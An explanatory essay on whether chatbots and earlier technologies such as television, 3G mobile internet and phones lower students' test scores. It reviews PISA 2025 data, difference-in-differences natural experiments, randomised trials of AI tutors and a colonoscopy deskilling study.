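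Several decisions also change the question being studied. Comparing scores in 2025 shows whether countries with more AI use score lower, while comparing changes in scores shows whether their scores fell more. Weighting countries equally gives a result for the average country, while weighting them by number of students gives a result for the average student and lets a few large countries dominate. Controlling for reported effort is questionable because lower effort may be part of the harm.

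A better multiverse starts from one question, such as whether reading scores fell more after 2022 in countries where more students took up chatbots. The question fixes the outcome, the comparison and the use of equal weights. Researchers could still choose between two measures of chatbot use, and between all countries and only those that met the sampling standards. If they always controlled for GDP and school closures, and could include or omit migrant share and coverage, they would have four sets of controls and 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 specifications. Sixteen results look less impressive than 12,288, but a reader could tell what they have in common and why they differ.

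Neither version adds any countries, so if the data from about 75 comparable education systems don't show a real effect, which the earlier calculation suggested is more likely than not, most of the specifications won't detect it either.

### Why thousands of models can agree and be wrong

Agreement among specifications shows that a result doesn't depend on any one of the choices that vary, but the specifications may still share an error. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on reading scores, but that reading at home has tended to decline more in countries where students took up chatbots faster. Nobody has measured this decline, so none of the specifications adjusts for it. If it correlates at 0.5 with chatbot use and at −0.6 with the change in scores, chatbot use and the change in scores will correlate at 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30, although neither affects the other.

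The five optional controls from the table can be added to this example in 32 combinations. Suppose that four of them have no connection with reading at home and that GDP per capita correlates with the decline in that reading at 0.7. In the 16 combinations without GDP, the correlation stays at −0.30. In the 16 with GDP, it shrinks only to −0.18, because GDP captures only part of the decline. Apart from sampling error, all 32 results are negative, so a researcher could correctly report that the correlation stayed negative under every combination of controls, even though the true effect is zero.

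Varying the weights, the sample of countries or the measure of chatbot use would turn the 32 results into hundreds without revealing that the association arose from reading at home. The test of the whole curve would not reveal this either, because it checks only whether an association as strong as the observed one could arise by chance.

Orben and Przybylski's comparison of screen time with eating potatoes suggests a more useful check. Researchers could run the same specifications on an outcome that chatbots can't have affected, such as the change in reading scores between 2015 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. If chatbot use in 2025 correlated with that change about as strongly as with the change after 2022, scores in the countries that later took up chatbots were already following a different trend, and the later association would be poor evidence of harm. If it correlated only with the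 later change, an earlier trend would be a less likely explanation, but something else that began after 2022 in the same countries could still be responsible.

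## When can population data support a causal claim?

One way to deal with unmeasured confounders is to compare people who got a technology early with people who got it late for a reason unrelated to their skill, such as a regulator's backlog. This is called a natural experiment because no researcher assigned the timing. Large datasets, including PISA's, are much more informative about a technology's effects when such a comparison is possible.

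### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a phone company builds its network along a country's coast in 2010 but doesn't reach the inland towns until 2014, because mountains slow the work. Fifteen-year-olds in both places take the same test in 2009 and 2012.

| Towns | Score in 2009 | Score in 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal (network from 2010) | 500 | 488 | −12 |
| Inland (no network until 2014) | 480 | 475 | −5 |
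| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the inland change in scores from the coastal change. Coastal scores fell by 12 points after the network arrived and inland scores fell by 5, so the estimate is −7. The subtraction removes anything that lowered scores equally in both places, which makes the network look more harmful when we compare only coastal scores before and after. It also removes the coast's permanent advantage, which makes the network look helpful when we compare only 2012 scores, where students with a network score 13 points higher than students without one.

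The 7 points are the effect of the network only if coastal scores would otherwise have fallen by 5, as inland scores did. This is the parallel-trends assumption. If the coast's main industry collapsed in 2010 and would have lowered students' scores there by 12 points anyway, the network had no effect. Researchers can check whether scores in the two places moved together before 2010. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this doesn't rule out a second event in the same year.

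The fixed-effects regressions for countries use the same kind of subtraction. They are weak because nobody knows why students took up devices faster in some countries than in others, and the reason may itself affect scores. Studies of earlier technologies had better information about why uptake differed, and they could compare places within one country.

### American television

Children's television viewing was once a popular explanation for falling scores too, including the 1970s decline in average verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, tested whether early viewing did lasting harm.

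The natural experiment came from a planning mistake. In September 1948 the US broadcasting regulator stopped issuing television licences because it had put stations in neighbouring markets too close together and their signals interfered. Redesigning the system took until April 1952. Cities that already had a station kept it, while many others had to wait for years. The test scores came from the Coleman Study, a 1965 survey of American schools that tested more than 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12.

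| Grade in 1965 | Year of birth | Television in a city served from 1948 | Television in a city served from 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1948 | All of childhood | From age 6 |
| 9 | 1951 | All of childhood | From age 3 |
| 6 | 1954 | All of childhood | All of childhood |

If early television damaged learning, twelfth graders in the city that got television late should do well compared with its sixth graders, and the city that got it early should show no such pattern. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign of this. In their preferred estimate, each additional year of television at home between the ages of 2 and 6 raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 per year. Of the four skills tested in every grade, reading gained the most, at 0.06, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

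The licence freeze did not assign television at random. Cities that got television early had, on average, five times the population of those that got it late, and 24% higher incomes. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore allowed the effects of city size and income to differ by grade. After this adjustment, the television exposure predicted by the timing of the first station had no significant relationship with the students' recorded characteristics, or with those of their teachers taken together.

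Ordinary correlations in the same data can be misleading. Gentzkow and Shapiro could make the association between viewing and scores strongly positive or strongly negative by choosing different control variables.

Their result does not rule out some harm. A loss of 0.03 standard deviations a year over five preschool years would total 0.15, or about 15 points on PISA's original scale. The study also covers only preschool viewing of 1950s programmes. More generally, it found that the effect depends on what television replaces. Children gained more if their mothers had not finished high school or if their families did not mainly speak English at home. For a child whose parents would otherwise have read aloud, the effect was smaller and may have been negative.

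### Norwegian television and the fall in IQ scores

In Norway, television apparently did harm. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, used the uneven spread of cable television across municipalities, which brought commercial channels to some children earlier than others. They relied on differences in supply because families who choose to buy more television may differ in other ways. Greater exposure during childhood lowered boys' scores on the ability test that Norwegian men take for military service, and their chances of finishing high school. It had no effect on girls' high school completion.

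Hernæs and colleagues attribute the losses to light entertainment, which took time from more demanding activities. The estimates were most negative for boys from more educated families. This agrees with the American finding that the effect depends on what television replaces, even though the average effects differ. The study's weak point is that cable companies choose where to build. If they built first in municipalities where boys' results were about to worsen for other reasons, the parallel-trends assumption would fail.

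The military's scores are also the evidence for a decline in IQ in Norway. IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade in many countries during the 20th century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect, but Norway's then fell. The average was 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975 and 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to Reason, an American magazine. IQ tests conventionally have a standard deviation of 15, so the fall of 2.9 points is about 0.19 standard deviations. This is equivalent to 19 PISA points, nearly as much as the OECD's average mathematics score fell between 2015 and 2025.

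One explanation for the decline in scores was that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. Younger brothers do not inherit systematically worse genes than older ones, so if the decline came only from a change in which families had children, it should not appear within families. If it came from changes in schools or leisure habits, younger brothers would tend to score lower. The study found that differences between brothers could account for the full rise, turning point and decline.

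The decline within families fully matches the overall decline only after several adjustments. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) explains that a simpler analysis also found a decline within families, but a substantially smaller one. The fuller analysis adjusted for changes in how later-born sons fare, the tendency of very high scorers to have brothers closer to the average, and missing scores. Towards the end of the period, more men had no score, and their brothers tended to score low, so the raw averages understated the decline.

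Comparing brothers rules out any cause that differs between families but is the same for all the sons in one family. It does not rule out causes that changed over time and reached brothers at different ages, including schooling, television and computers. Bratsberg says the analysis does not identify which of these was responsible.

In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue that schools moved away from memorisation just as people began to rely on calculators and the internet, and that both changes contributed to the reversal in Norway and other rich countries. Their explanation draws on the difference between declarative memory, which holds facts that people consciously recall, and procedural memory, which makes practised skills automatic. Children who repeatedly recall that 4 × 3 = 12 eventually know it without effort and can then concentrate on harder problems.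 If they always use a calculator, they miss that practice and are less likely to notice a wrong answer, because they have no expectation to compare it with.

This is mainly a theory of failure to learn. It is plausible, and the memory research that Oakley and colleagues cite supports parts of it, but that research does not show that the mechanism caused Norway's decline. The dates also limit which devices could have caused it. Men born in 1976 turned 18 in 1994, before most homes had the internet, and those born in 1991 turned 18 in 2009, when smartphones were still new. Calculators and television fit these dates much better than phones do, and chatbots came too late to have played a part.

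The pattern across the parts of the test gives the theory some support, because it fits a loss of practice in arithmetic better than a general decline in thinking. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the decline came mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning, and that a fall in general mental ability did not explain it. Less practice at mental arithmetic could explain the numerical part. The fall in word comprehension may reflect outdated vocabulary, since the army has used the same test since 1954 and a word that was common then may be rare now. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of such tests, reports that earlier researchers had suggested both digital calculation tools and outdated vocabulary as explanations.

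An ageing vocabulary test is a serious problem for a national trend but a smaller one for the cable study by Hernæs and colleagues. If an old word became equally unfamiliar in every municipality, difference-in-differences would subtract its effect. The evidence that commercial television lowered boys' scores is therefore stronger than any evidence that calculators did.

### Mobile internet and PISA

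Jain and Stemper (2025), in *3G Internet and Human Capital Development*, applied difference-in-differences to PISA itself. They matched 2.5 million test-takers in 82 countries between 2000 and 2018 to maps of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for everyday use of the internet on a phone. PISA does not publish a school's location, but it does record whether the school is in a village, town, city or large city. Jain and Stemper calculated 3G coverage for each type of place in each country, such as villages in Italy, which gave them 291 areas. Their equation is

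score_icut = γ × 3G_cut + controls + φ_cu + κ_ut + τ_ct + ε_icut

Here i is the student, c the country, u the type of place and t the year. The variable 3G_cut is the share of people in the area who had 3G coverage during the year before the test, and γ is the effect of going from no coverage to full coverage. The term φ_cu removes permanent differences between areas, and κ_ut removes changes over time that affect the same type of place, such as villages, in every country.

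The important addition is τ_ct, a separate effect for each country in each year. It removes anything that raised or lowered scores throughout a country that year, such as a new curriculum, a recession or a change in the test's language. Comparisons of whole countries cannot include this term, because it would also absorb all the differences in technology. The estimate here comes from comparing places in the same country that got 3G at different times.

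Full coverage lowered scores by 0.073 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.047 in reading and 0.041 in science. The table gives these effects in PISA points, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Subject | Estimated effect of full 3G coverage | 95% interval | OECD average change, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −7 points | −12 to −2 | −22 points |
| Reading | −5 points | −9 to 0 | −28 points |
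| Science | −4 points | −9 to 0 | −7 points |

Students with 3G coverage also reported spending about five more hours online each week, four of them outside school. The losses were largest among low-scoring students, and exposure at ages 13 to 15 mattered more than exposure in earlier childhood. Before 3G arrived, scores in the areas about to get it were moving in the same way as scores elsewhere. Jain and Stemper also ran 600 tests in which they randomly assigned areas the coverage histories of other areas, and only two gave a more negative result than the actual histories did.

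### How much of the decline could 3G explain?

Dividing the estimates by the OECD changes greatly overstates how much of the fall in scores 3G could explain, because 3G spread rapidly in OECD countries between 2003 and 2009. The calculation attributes to 3G about a third of the fall in mathematics, a sixth in reading and more than half in science. But if coverage was already 90% in 2015, for example, extending it to the remaining 10% would have lowered mathematics scores by less than 1 point over the next decade.

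The estimates are also weak evidence about rich countries, where the debate started. When Jain and Stemper analysed all three subjects together, the estimated effect of 3G coverage was a loss of about 5 points in poorer countries and a gain of half a point in the 33 countries that were already rich in 2000. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval for the rich countries from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 9. A moderate effect there is possible, but a loss of 28 points in reading from 3G coverage alone is not credible.

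Someone who blames smartphones could reply that coverage is a poor measure of what changed after 2015. The network was already there, but teenagers spent more time on social media and the apps became better at holding their attention. That may be right, but it is a different claim, which this study cannot test. The country-year effects also remove any harm that 3G did to a whole country at once, such as by leading teachers everywhere to assign shorter texts.

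The main technical weakness is that coverage differed little within countries. In most countries, all types of place passed 10% coverage within three years of each other, the gap between two PISA rounds. The coverage maps begin in 2007, so Jain and Stemper had to estimate earlier coverage from the month each country's first network opened.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. Without controls for each country and each type of place in each year, the mathematics loss shrinks to about 3 points and the science loss to less than 1, and neither differs significantly from zero. Two other methods, which treat 3G as either present or absent, give losses of 14 to 27 points. The main estimates are preferable because those two methods can't include country-year controls here, as too little variation would remain. Still, the wide range of results should reduce confidence in any exact figure.

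*Impact of 3G Mobile Internet on Education in Brazil* (Bessone, Dahis and Ho, 2020) is harder to reconcile with the global result. The study compared municipalities that got 3G at different times. It found no effect on the scores of fifth or ninth graders, and ruled out effects as large as 0.01 standard deviations two years after 3G arrived. Jain and Stemper estimate that each year of exposure at ages 13 to 15 lowers scores by 0.025 standard deviations. Ninth graders in Brazil are usually 14 or 15, so two years of exposure should have lowered their scores by about 0.05, five times the size of effect ruled out in Brazil.

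Jain and Stemper object that the Brazilian study used average scores for municipalities and had no detailed data on internet use. The first objection is weak because coverage also varied by municipality, so the averages still allow a comparison between places with different coverage. The second is fair, since the study can't show whether students in newly covered places went online more. Brazil may also differ from other countries, but it is a middle-income country, where the effect should be larger than in rich ones, according to the global study.

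### School phone bans

Evidence can also come from bans, which take a technology away. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) compared English secondary schools before and after they banned phones. Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations, mostly because low-achieving students improved. *The impact of banning mobile phones in Swedish secondary schools* (Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2020) repeated the analysis, found no improvement and could rule out even small gains.

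Schools that choose to ban phones may be changing in other ways too, for example under a stricter new head. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) reduces this problem by studying a Florida ban that schools did not choose. It compares schools where students had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less, because the ban should affect the first group more. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black students, and test scores improved in the second year. Unexcused absences also fell, which Figlio and Özek think may explain much of the gain in scores.

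If the bans worked partly by getting students to attend, higher scores would not show that phones had weakened anyone's ability to concentrate. The ban studies also can't measure the total effect of phones on learning, because a ban has no direct effect outside school, where four of the five additional weekly hours online in the 3G study were spent.

### What varies in access to AI

PISA data cannot yet support a study of chatbots like the one on 3G, because ChatGPT did not reach cities years before villages. Researchers have to look instead for interruptions in access to AI and for organisations that introduced it gradually.

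Action by Italy's data protection authority interrupted access to ChatGPT there for most of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the interruption and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

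The fall in output could reflect two days spent looking for a way round the block just as well as lost skill. The quick recovery does not show that the developers could work well without ChatGPT, because many may have regained access. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, which left little time for skills to fade.

The closest thing to a test of unassisted performance comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and workers with access to it resolved about 15% more problems per hour. When the software failed and workers had to answer customers without suggestions, those who had already used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement was greater after longer use.

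This is evidence that the workers learned rather than lost skill. It is stronger evidence than a comparison of users and non-users because the workers did not choose when the software would fail. However, they still read each suggestion and decided what to send. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay unread may get no such practice. The study also measured performance in one job, where speed matters and many problems recur, so the result may not extend to reading a difficult text or learning algebra.

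School bans on chatbots could provide a similar comparison for students, but many students would keep using chatbots at home. If each user loses 20 points and a ban reduces the share of users from 50% to 40%, average scores would rise by only 2 points. A study of a ban would have to measure how much use fell, because otherwise a result near zero could mean either that chatbots are harmless or that students kept using them.

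Differences between languages are another possible source of variation, since early chatbots worked better in English than in languages with little text online. Comparing countries by language would again mix AI's effects with other differences between countries, because languages with little text online are often those of poorer countries. Comparing schools that teach in different languages within one bilingual region would be better. Even then, the schools' scores would have to follow parallel trends in the absence of AI, and a teaching reform in only one of the languages could produce a difference unrelated to AI.

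## What do studies of individuals show about AI and skill?

PISA 2025 asked students about chatbots and tested the same students in science, so researchers can use it to compare users with non-users, which they can't do with national averages. Several research teams have also run trials, giving AI to some people and not others. These studies are the most direct evidence on AI and skill, though nearly all of them are of people learning something new.

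### Chatbot users in PISA 2025

In OECD countries, 46% of students use a chatbot at least once a week to help them learn. The OECD reports that students who use AI for specific tasks, such as summarising a text, drafting an assignment or researching a topic, score about 20 points lower in science than students who don't. After adjusting for family background, students who have AI draft text for their assignments daily or almost daily average 481 points, compared with 509 for those who never or almost never do, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

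The pattern is different for the more general use of AI "to help me learn". Students who say they use it this way weekly score about the same as non-users, while those who do so almost every day, or twice a month or less, score lower.

These gaps measure the effect of AI only if users and non-users are otherwise alike. A student who finds science hard has more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so low scores may lead to AI use rather than result from it. Even a slight tendency of this kind would be enough to produce such gaps. Scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the stronger half of students outscores the weaker half by about 160 points on average. If 56% of the weaker half and 44% of the stronger half used chatbots for a task, users would score 19 points lower than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

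Adjusting for family background does not solve this problem. The OECD estimates what users and non-users would score if they had the same socio-economic status. Non-users tend to come from poorer homes, which lowers their average, so the adjustment should widen the gap in non-users' favour. For example, if users' home advantages add 8 points to their average and they still score 12 points lower than non-users, the adjusted gap is 20 points. But two students from equally wealthy homes can differ in ability and motivation, and PISA has no earlier test to show which of them was behind before ChatGPT appeared.

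The scores of occasional users suggest that AI users and non-users differ in other ways that affect their scores. For summarising and research, students who use AI between once a month and twice a week outscore those who use it twice a year or less. Asking a chatbot to summarise two texts a year can hardly lower a student's science score, so the low scores of these rare users must have another cause. The OECD finds that non-users are more willing than infrequent users to seek help when they are stuck. Daily use could plausibly do harm, but daily users may also differ from non-users in similar ways.

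National averages can help test whether AI use causes the gap between users and non-users. If half of all students used AI for these tasks and each lost 20 points as a result, the average science score would have fallen by 10 points since 2022, when almost nobody used chatbots. It did not change significantly. An unrelated improvement could have cancelled the loss, but a simpler explanation is that much of the gap would exist without AI.

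Schools may influence how well students use chatbots. About six in ten students say their teachers have asked them to assess the quality of AI-generated information. The Star reports that among daily AI users, those who do this regularly score 13 points higher. But students from advantaged homes get such lessons more often, and the OECD finds no average association between the lessons and science scores after accounting for students' backgrounds.

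The OECD writes that the results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use" and may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. This caution is justified because the survey is poor evidence that AI lowered heavy users' scores, even though it is good evidence that their scores are lower.

### Practising with a chatbot

A randomised trial deals with selection by assigning access to AI at random. The best-known one, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classrooms in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, a second used a version that gave hints written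 by teachers, and a third had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, but its users only matched the control group on the exam. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the lower exam scores among users of the ordinary chatbot reflect a failure to learn.

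Good work with AI can also overstate people's skill outside trials. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did afterwards without it. Hausman and colleagues, as described in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), compared the grades of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university before and after ChatGPT's release. In courses where take-home work determined most of the grade, average grades rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to other courses. They attribute this rise to AI replacing students' effort, not to greater skill.

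Programmers can also finish a task without learning from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz taken shortly afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, developers who asked the assistant to explain the code it wrote scored higher than those who only delegated the work.

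In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students did programming tasks without AI and 29 did them with it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI accurately recalled a line of code from their own submission, compared with 48% of those with AI. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. But people remember less of what they did not write, and forgetting a line does not prove that a student failed to understand the program. The students without AI also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so the extra time may explain part of their better recall.

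### When the chatbot helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, removed the difference in time and got the opposite result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use any AI tool and which could use none. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so.

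Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than other students on an AI-free test taken immediately afterwards. On a longer, unannounced test a week later, they scored 0.21 higher, though this narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The first gain may be overstated, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during that test. Excluding those who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating cannot explain the gain there.

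The chat logs show what each student asked the AI to do. The table gives differences from the control group, in standard deviations.

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later | Unaided test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain and advise | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| To do the work | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

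Students who had AI do the work submitted by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. The last row covers only about seven people, and they chose to use AI that way. A student who cares little about carbon capture may both delegate the essay and learn less with or without AI.

Better evidence comes from trials that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four, including the Turkish one, encouraging learners to work with the AI instead of taking answers from it raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, learners who used a specially designed tutor learned no more than those who used ChatGPT. In the last, written advice led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. How people use AI therefore seems to affect how much they learn,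 but telling them to use it well is not always enough to improve learning.

Differences in subject may also help explain why the trials disagree. A student can learn how carbon capture works by reading a clear explanation, but learning to solve equations or write code takes practice, and a chatbot can do that work in the student's place. Contractor and Reyes also note that AI may reduce the time people spend studying, which their design deliberately prevented. Their result is good evidence that a chatbot can make 35 minutes of study more productive, but it doesn't show that students at home will still study for that long.

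Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of AI supporting practice and of AI replacing it among 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that does not enforce any limit on AI. Yao matched them to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns fit the idea that these competitions admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. But the study did not assign these habits at random, and the most committed programmers would probably practise more and qualify more often even without AI.

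### Tutors built for the classroom

Teachers can design AI tools that make it harder for students to skip the work. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this approach. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and optimisation, over three semesters. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce AI at once and which would wait a term. Instructors designed their own tools, including coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, simulated business meetings and unlimited practice problems. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before they saw the solution.

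On supervised exams without AI, students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) relative to those in the classes that waited. The interval is wide for a trial of 7,200 students because the trial randomised a few dozen classes rather than individual students.

Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students, but the trial does not establish this because no classes received a centrally designed tool for comparison. Instructors who rethink a course and get technical support may also teach it better, with or without AI. The result is still strong evidence that bringing AI into a course need not reduce learning. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish one.

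The two trials may have reached opposite results because the ordinary chatbot in Turkey would give students the answer, while most of the university tools made them try first. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Turkish version with hints produced no gain either. Time may also matter, because the Turkish students took their exam within the same 90-minute session, whereas the university students had a term to learn with the tools.

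Schools in poorer countries may have more to gain. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on questions their teacher had prepared, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages.

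In a trial run by Google, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), which Google equates with more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Stronger students gained more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis in advance and hired an outside organisation to test the students. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 students at the end of the trial, about 93% of those who enrolled.

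Students also used the tool far more than the researchers expected. In the Gemini classes, 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours of use, whereas voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%, according to Google and Fab AI. Teachers built Gemini into their lessons, so the trial does not show what would happen if a school just made an AI tutor available.

Even when students take part, comparisons of AI with human teaching can be hard to interpret. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned 2,383 people to an hour with a human tutor, an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, or no tutoring, then retested them on questions from the GRE, an American test for graduate admission. Human and AI tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains. People can learn how to approach a type of question in an hour, but a study of such a short session can't show how years of dependence on AI would affect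 their skills.

### What people remember later

Students could score higher on the day they use a tool but retain less, so a delayed test matters. In a randomised trial by Barcaui, business students at a Brazilian university studied AI concepts with or without unrestricted access to ChatGPT. On a test 45 days later, those who had used it scored about 11 percentage points lower, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) calls it a clean trial but objects to citing it as proof of irreversible harm, because a single delayed test can't show whether the students who knew less at that point would later catch up.

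Barcaui found the opposite effect on delayed tests from Contractor and Reyes. One study tested students after six weeks and the other after one, but the studies also differed in their students, material and instructions, so the difference in delay may not be the reason.

How much people retain also depends on what they do after the first lesson. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with AI support before receiving instruction, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of further practice and followed them for seven weeks. The initial exercise could improve understanding, but lasting learning depended on how the later practice was organised, which a test at the end of the first lesson would not have shown.

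*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an adaptive mathematics programme, which chooses problems according to what a student seems to know. After generative AI arrived, students began to spend less time on problems that AI could easily solve, but only when they were unsupervised. They later remembered less of that material on supervised tests. Better software or easier problems are unlikely to explain the faster work, because they would have sped up supervised work too. However, students' use of AI was inferred from their speed and not directly observed.

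### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

The largest estimate of harm comes from a study of ordinary use over a longer period. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The study was observational. Students reported in June 2025 when they had started using AI, and the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare changes in these students' results with changes among students who had never used it.

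Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they spent 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam.

Before students started using AI, their exam scores were almost identical to those of non-users and moved in parallel with them. This rules out the simplest form of selection, in which weak students turn to AI. But something else could still have changed when a student started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere. Their child might start using AI because nobody is there to help, and do worse in school because the parents are gone.

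Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who were not using AI lost more than 20% over any six months. If family crises often caused losses that large, more non-users should have suffered them. This is a convincing argument that such events don't explain the whole effect, though smaller shocks could explain part of it. The World Bank thinks that part is probably minor.

The size of the effect is the best reason for doubt. A 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average marks, but average marks vary less than marks in a single subject. Measured against the spread within one subject, as is more usual, the fall is about 0.7 standard deviations. That would be about 70 points in PISA, where students who draft with AI daily score 28 points lower than those who never do. For both figures to reflect the same effect, daily users would have had to score 42 points higher than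 similar non-users if AI did not exist. More probably, the effect in this county is unusual, or the monthly exams detect a loss that PISA does not. Those exams cover recent lessons and often resemble the homework, so students who skipped the homework would do especially badly on them.

The entrance exams cover several years of work, so they are a better measure of lasting learning. However, the average loss on each exam was only 7% among all students who had taken up AI. The larger figures of 18% and 24% depend on students who had started by mid-2023, when few in the county used AI.

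*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) found no comparable harm. It identified places where students probably used ChatGPT heavily for schoolwork by how much activity dropped during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024. Average high-school test scores in those places showed no meaningful effect in either direction. A comparison of averages could miss losses among some students that are offset by gains among others, but it would be much less likely to miss a 20% loss among most students.

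The Chinese data also help separate the effect of AI itself from the effect of doing less work. About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than even the fastest students without AI, received high marks for it and did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores. In this county, careful use did little damage, but it was rare among the students who had spent the longest on homework before taking up AI. According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay strongly critical of AI in schools, Strömberg told its author that only four students spent more than 65 minutes on homework more than five months after taking up AI.

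The estimated loss after five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, possibly because students or teachers adapted. According to the essay, newer AI agents could reverse this improvement because they can complete whole assignments with even less involvement from the student.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill they already have after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and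 the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and accounting for patients' age and sex did not remove it. Park and colleagues converted this decline, which is 21% in relative terms, into a forgetting rate.

If the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting, they might have searched less carefully without it. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them besides the AI. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

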